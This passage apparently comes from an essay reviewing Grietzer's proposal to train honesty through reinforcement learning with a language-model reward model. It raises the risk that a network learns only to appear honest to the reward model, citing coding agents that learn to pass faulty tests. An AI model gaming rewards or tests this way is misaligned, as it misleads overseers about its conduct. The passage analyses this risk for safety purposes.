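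The training method raises a more practical difficulty. Grietzer proposes reinforcement learning in which a reward model, probably itself a language model, rates each action for a quality such as honesty. A network trained this way could learn to act honestly, or it could just learn to produce actions that the reward model rates as honest, much as coding agents learn to pass faulty tests. He suggests using the trained network to build a better reward model and repeating the process, with human experts judging whether each new reward model is an improvement. This would work only as long as the experts could distinguish honest actions from those that only appear honest.
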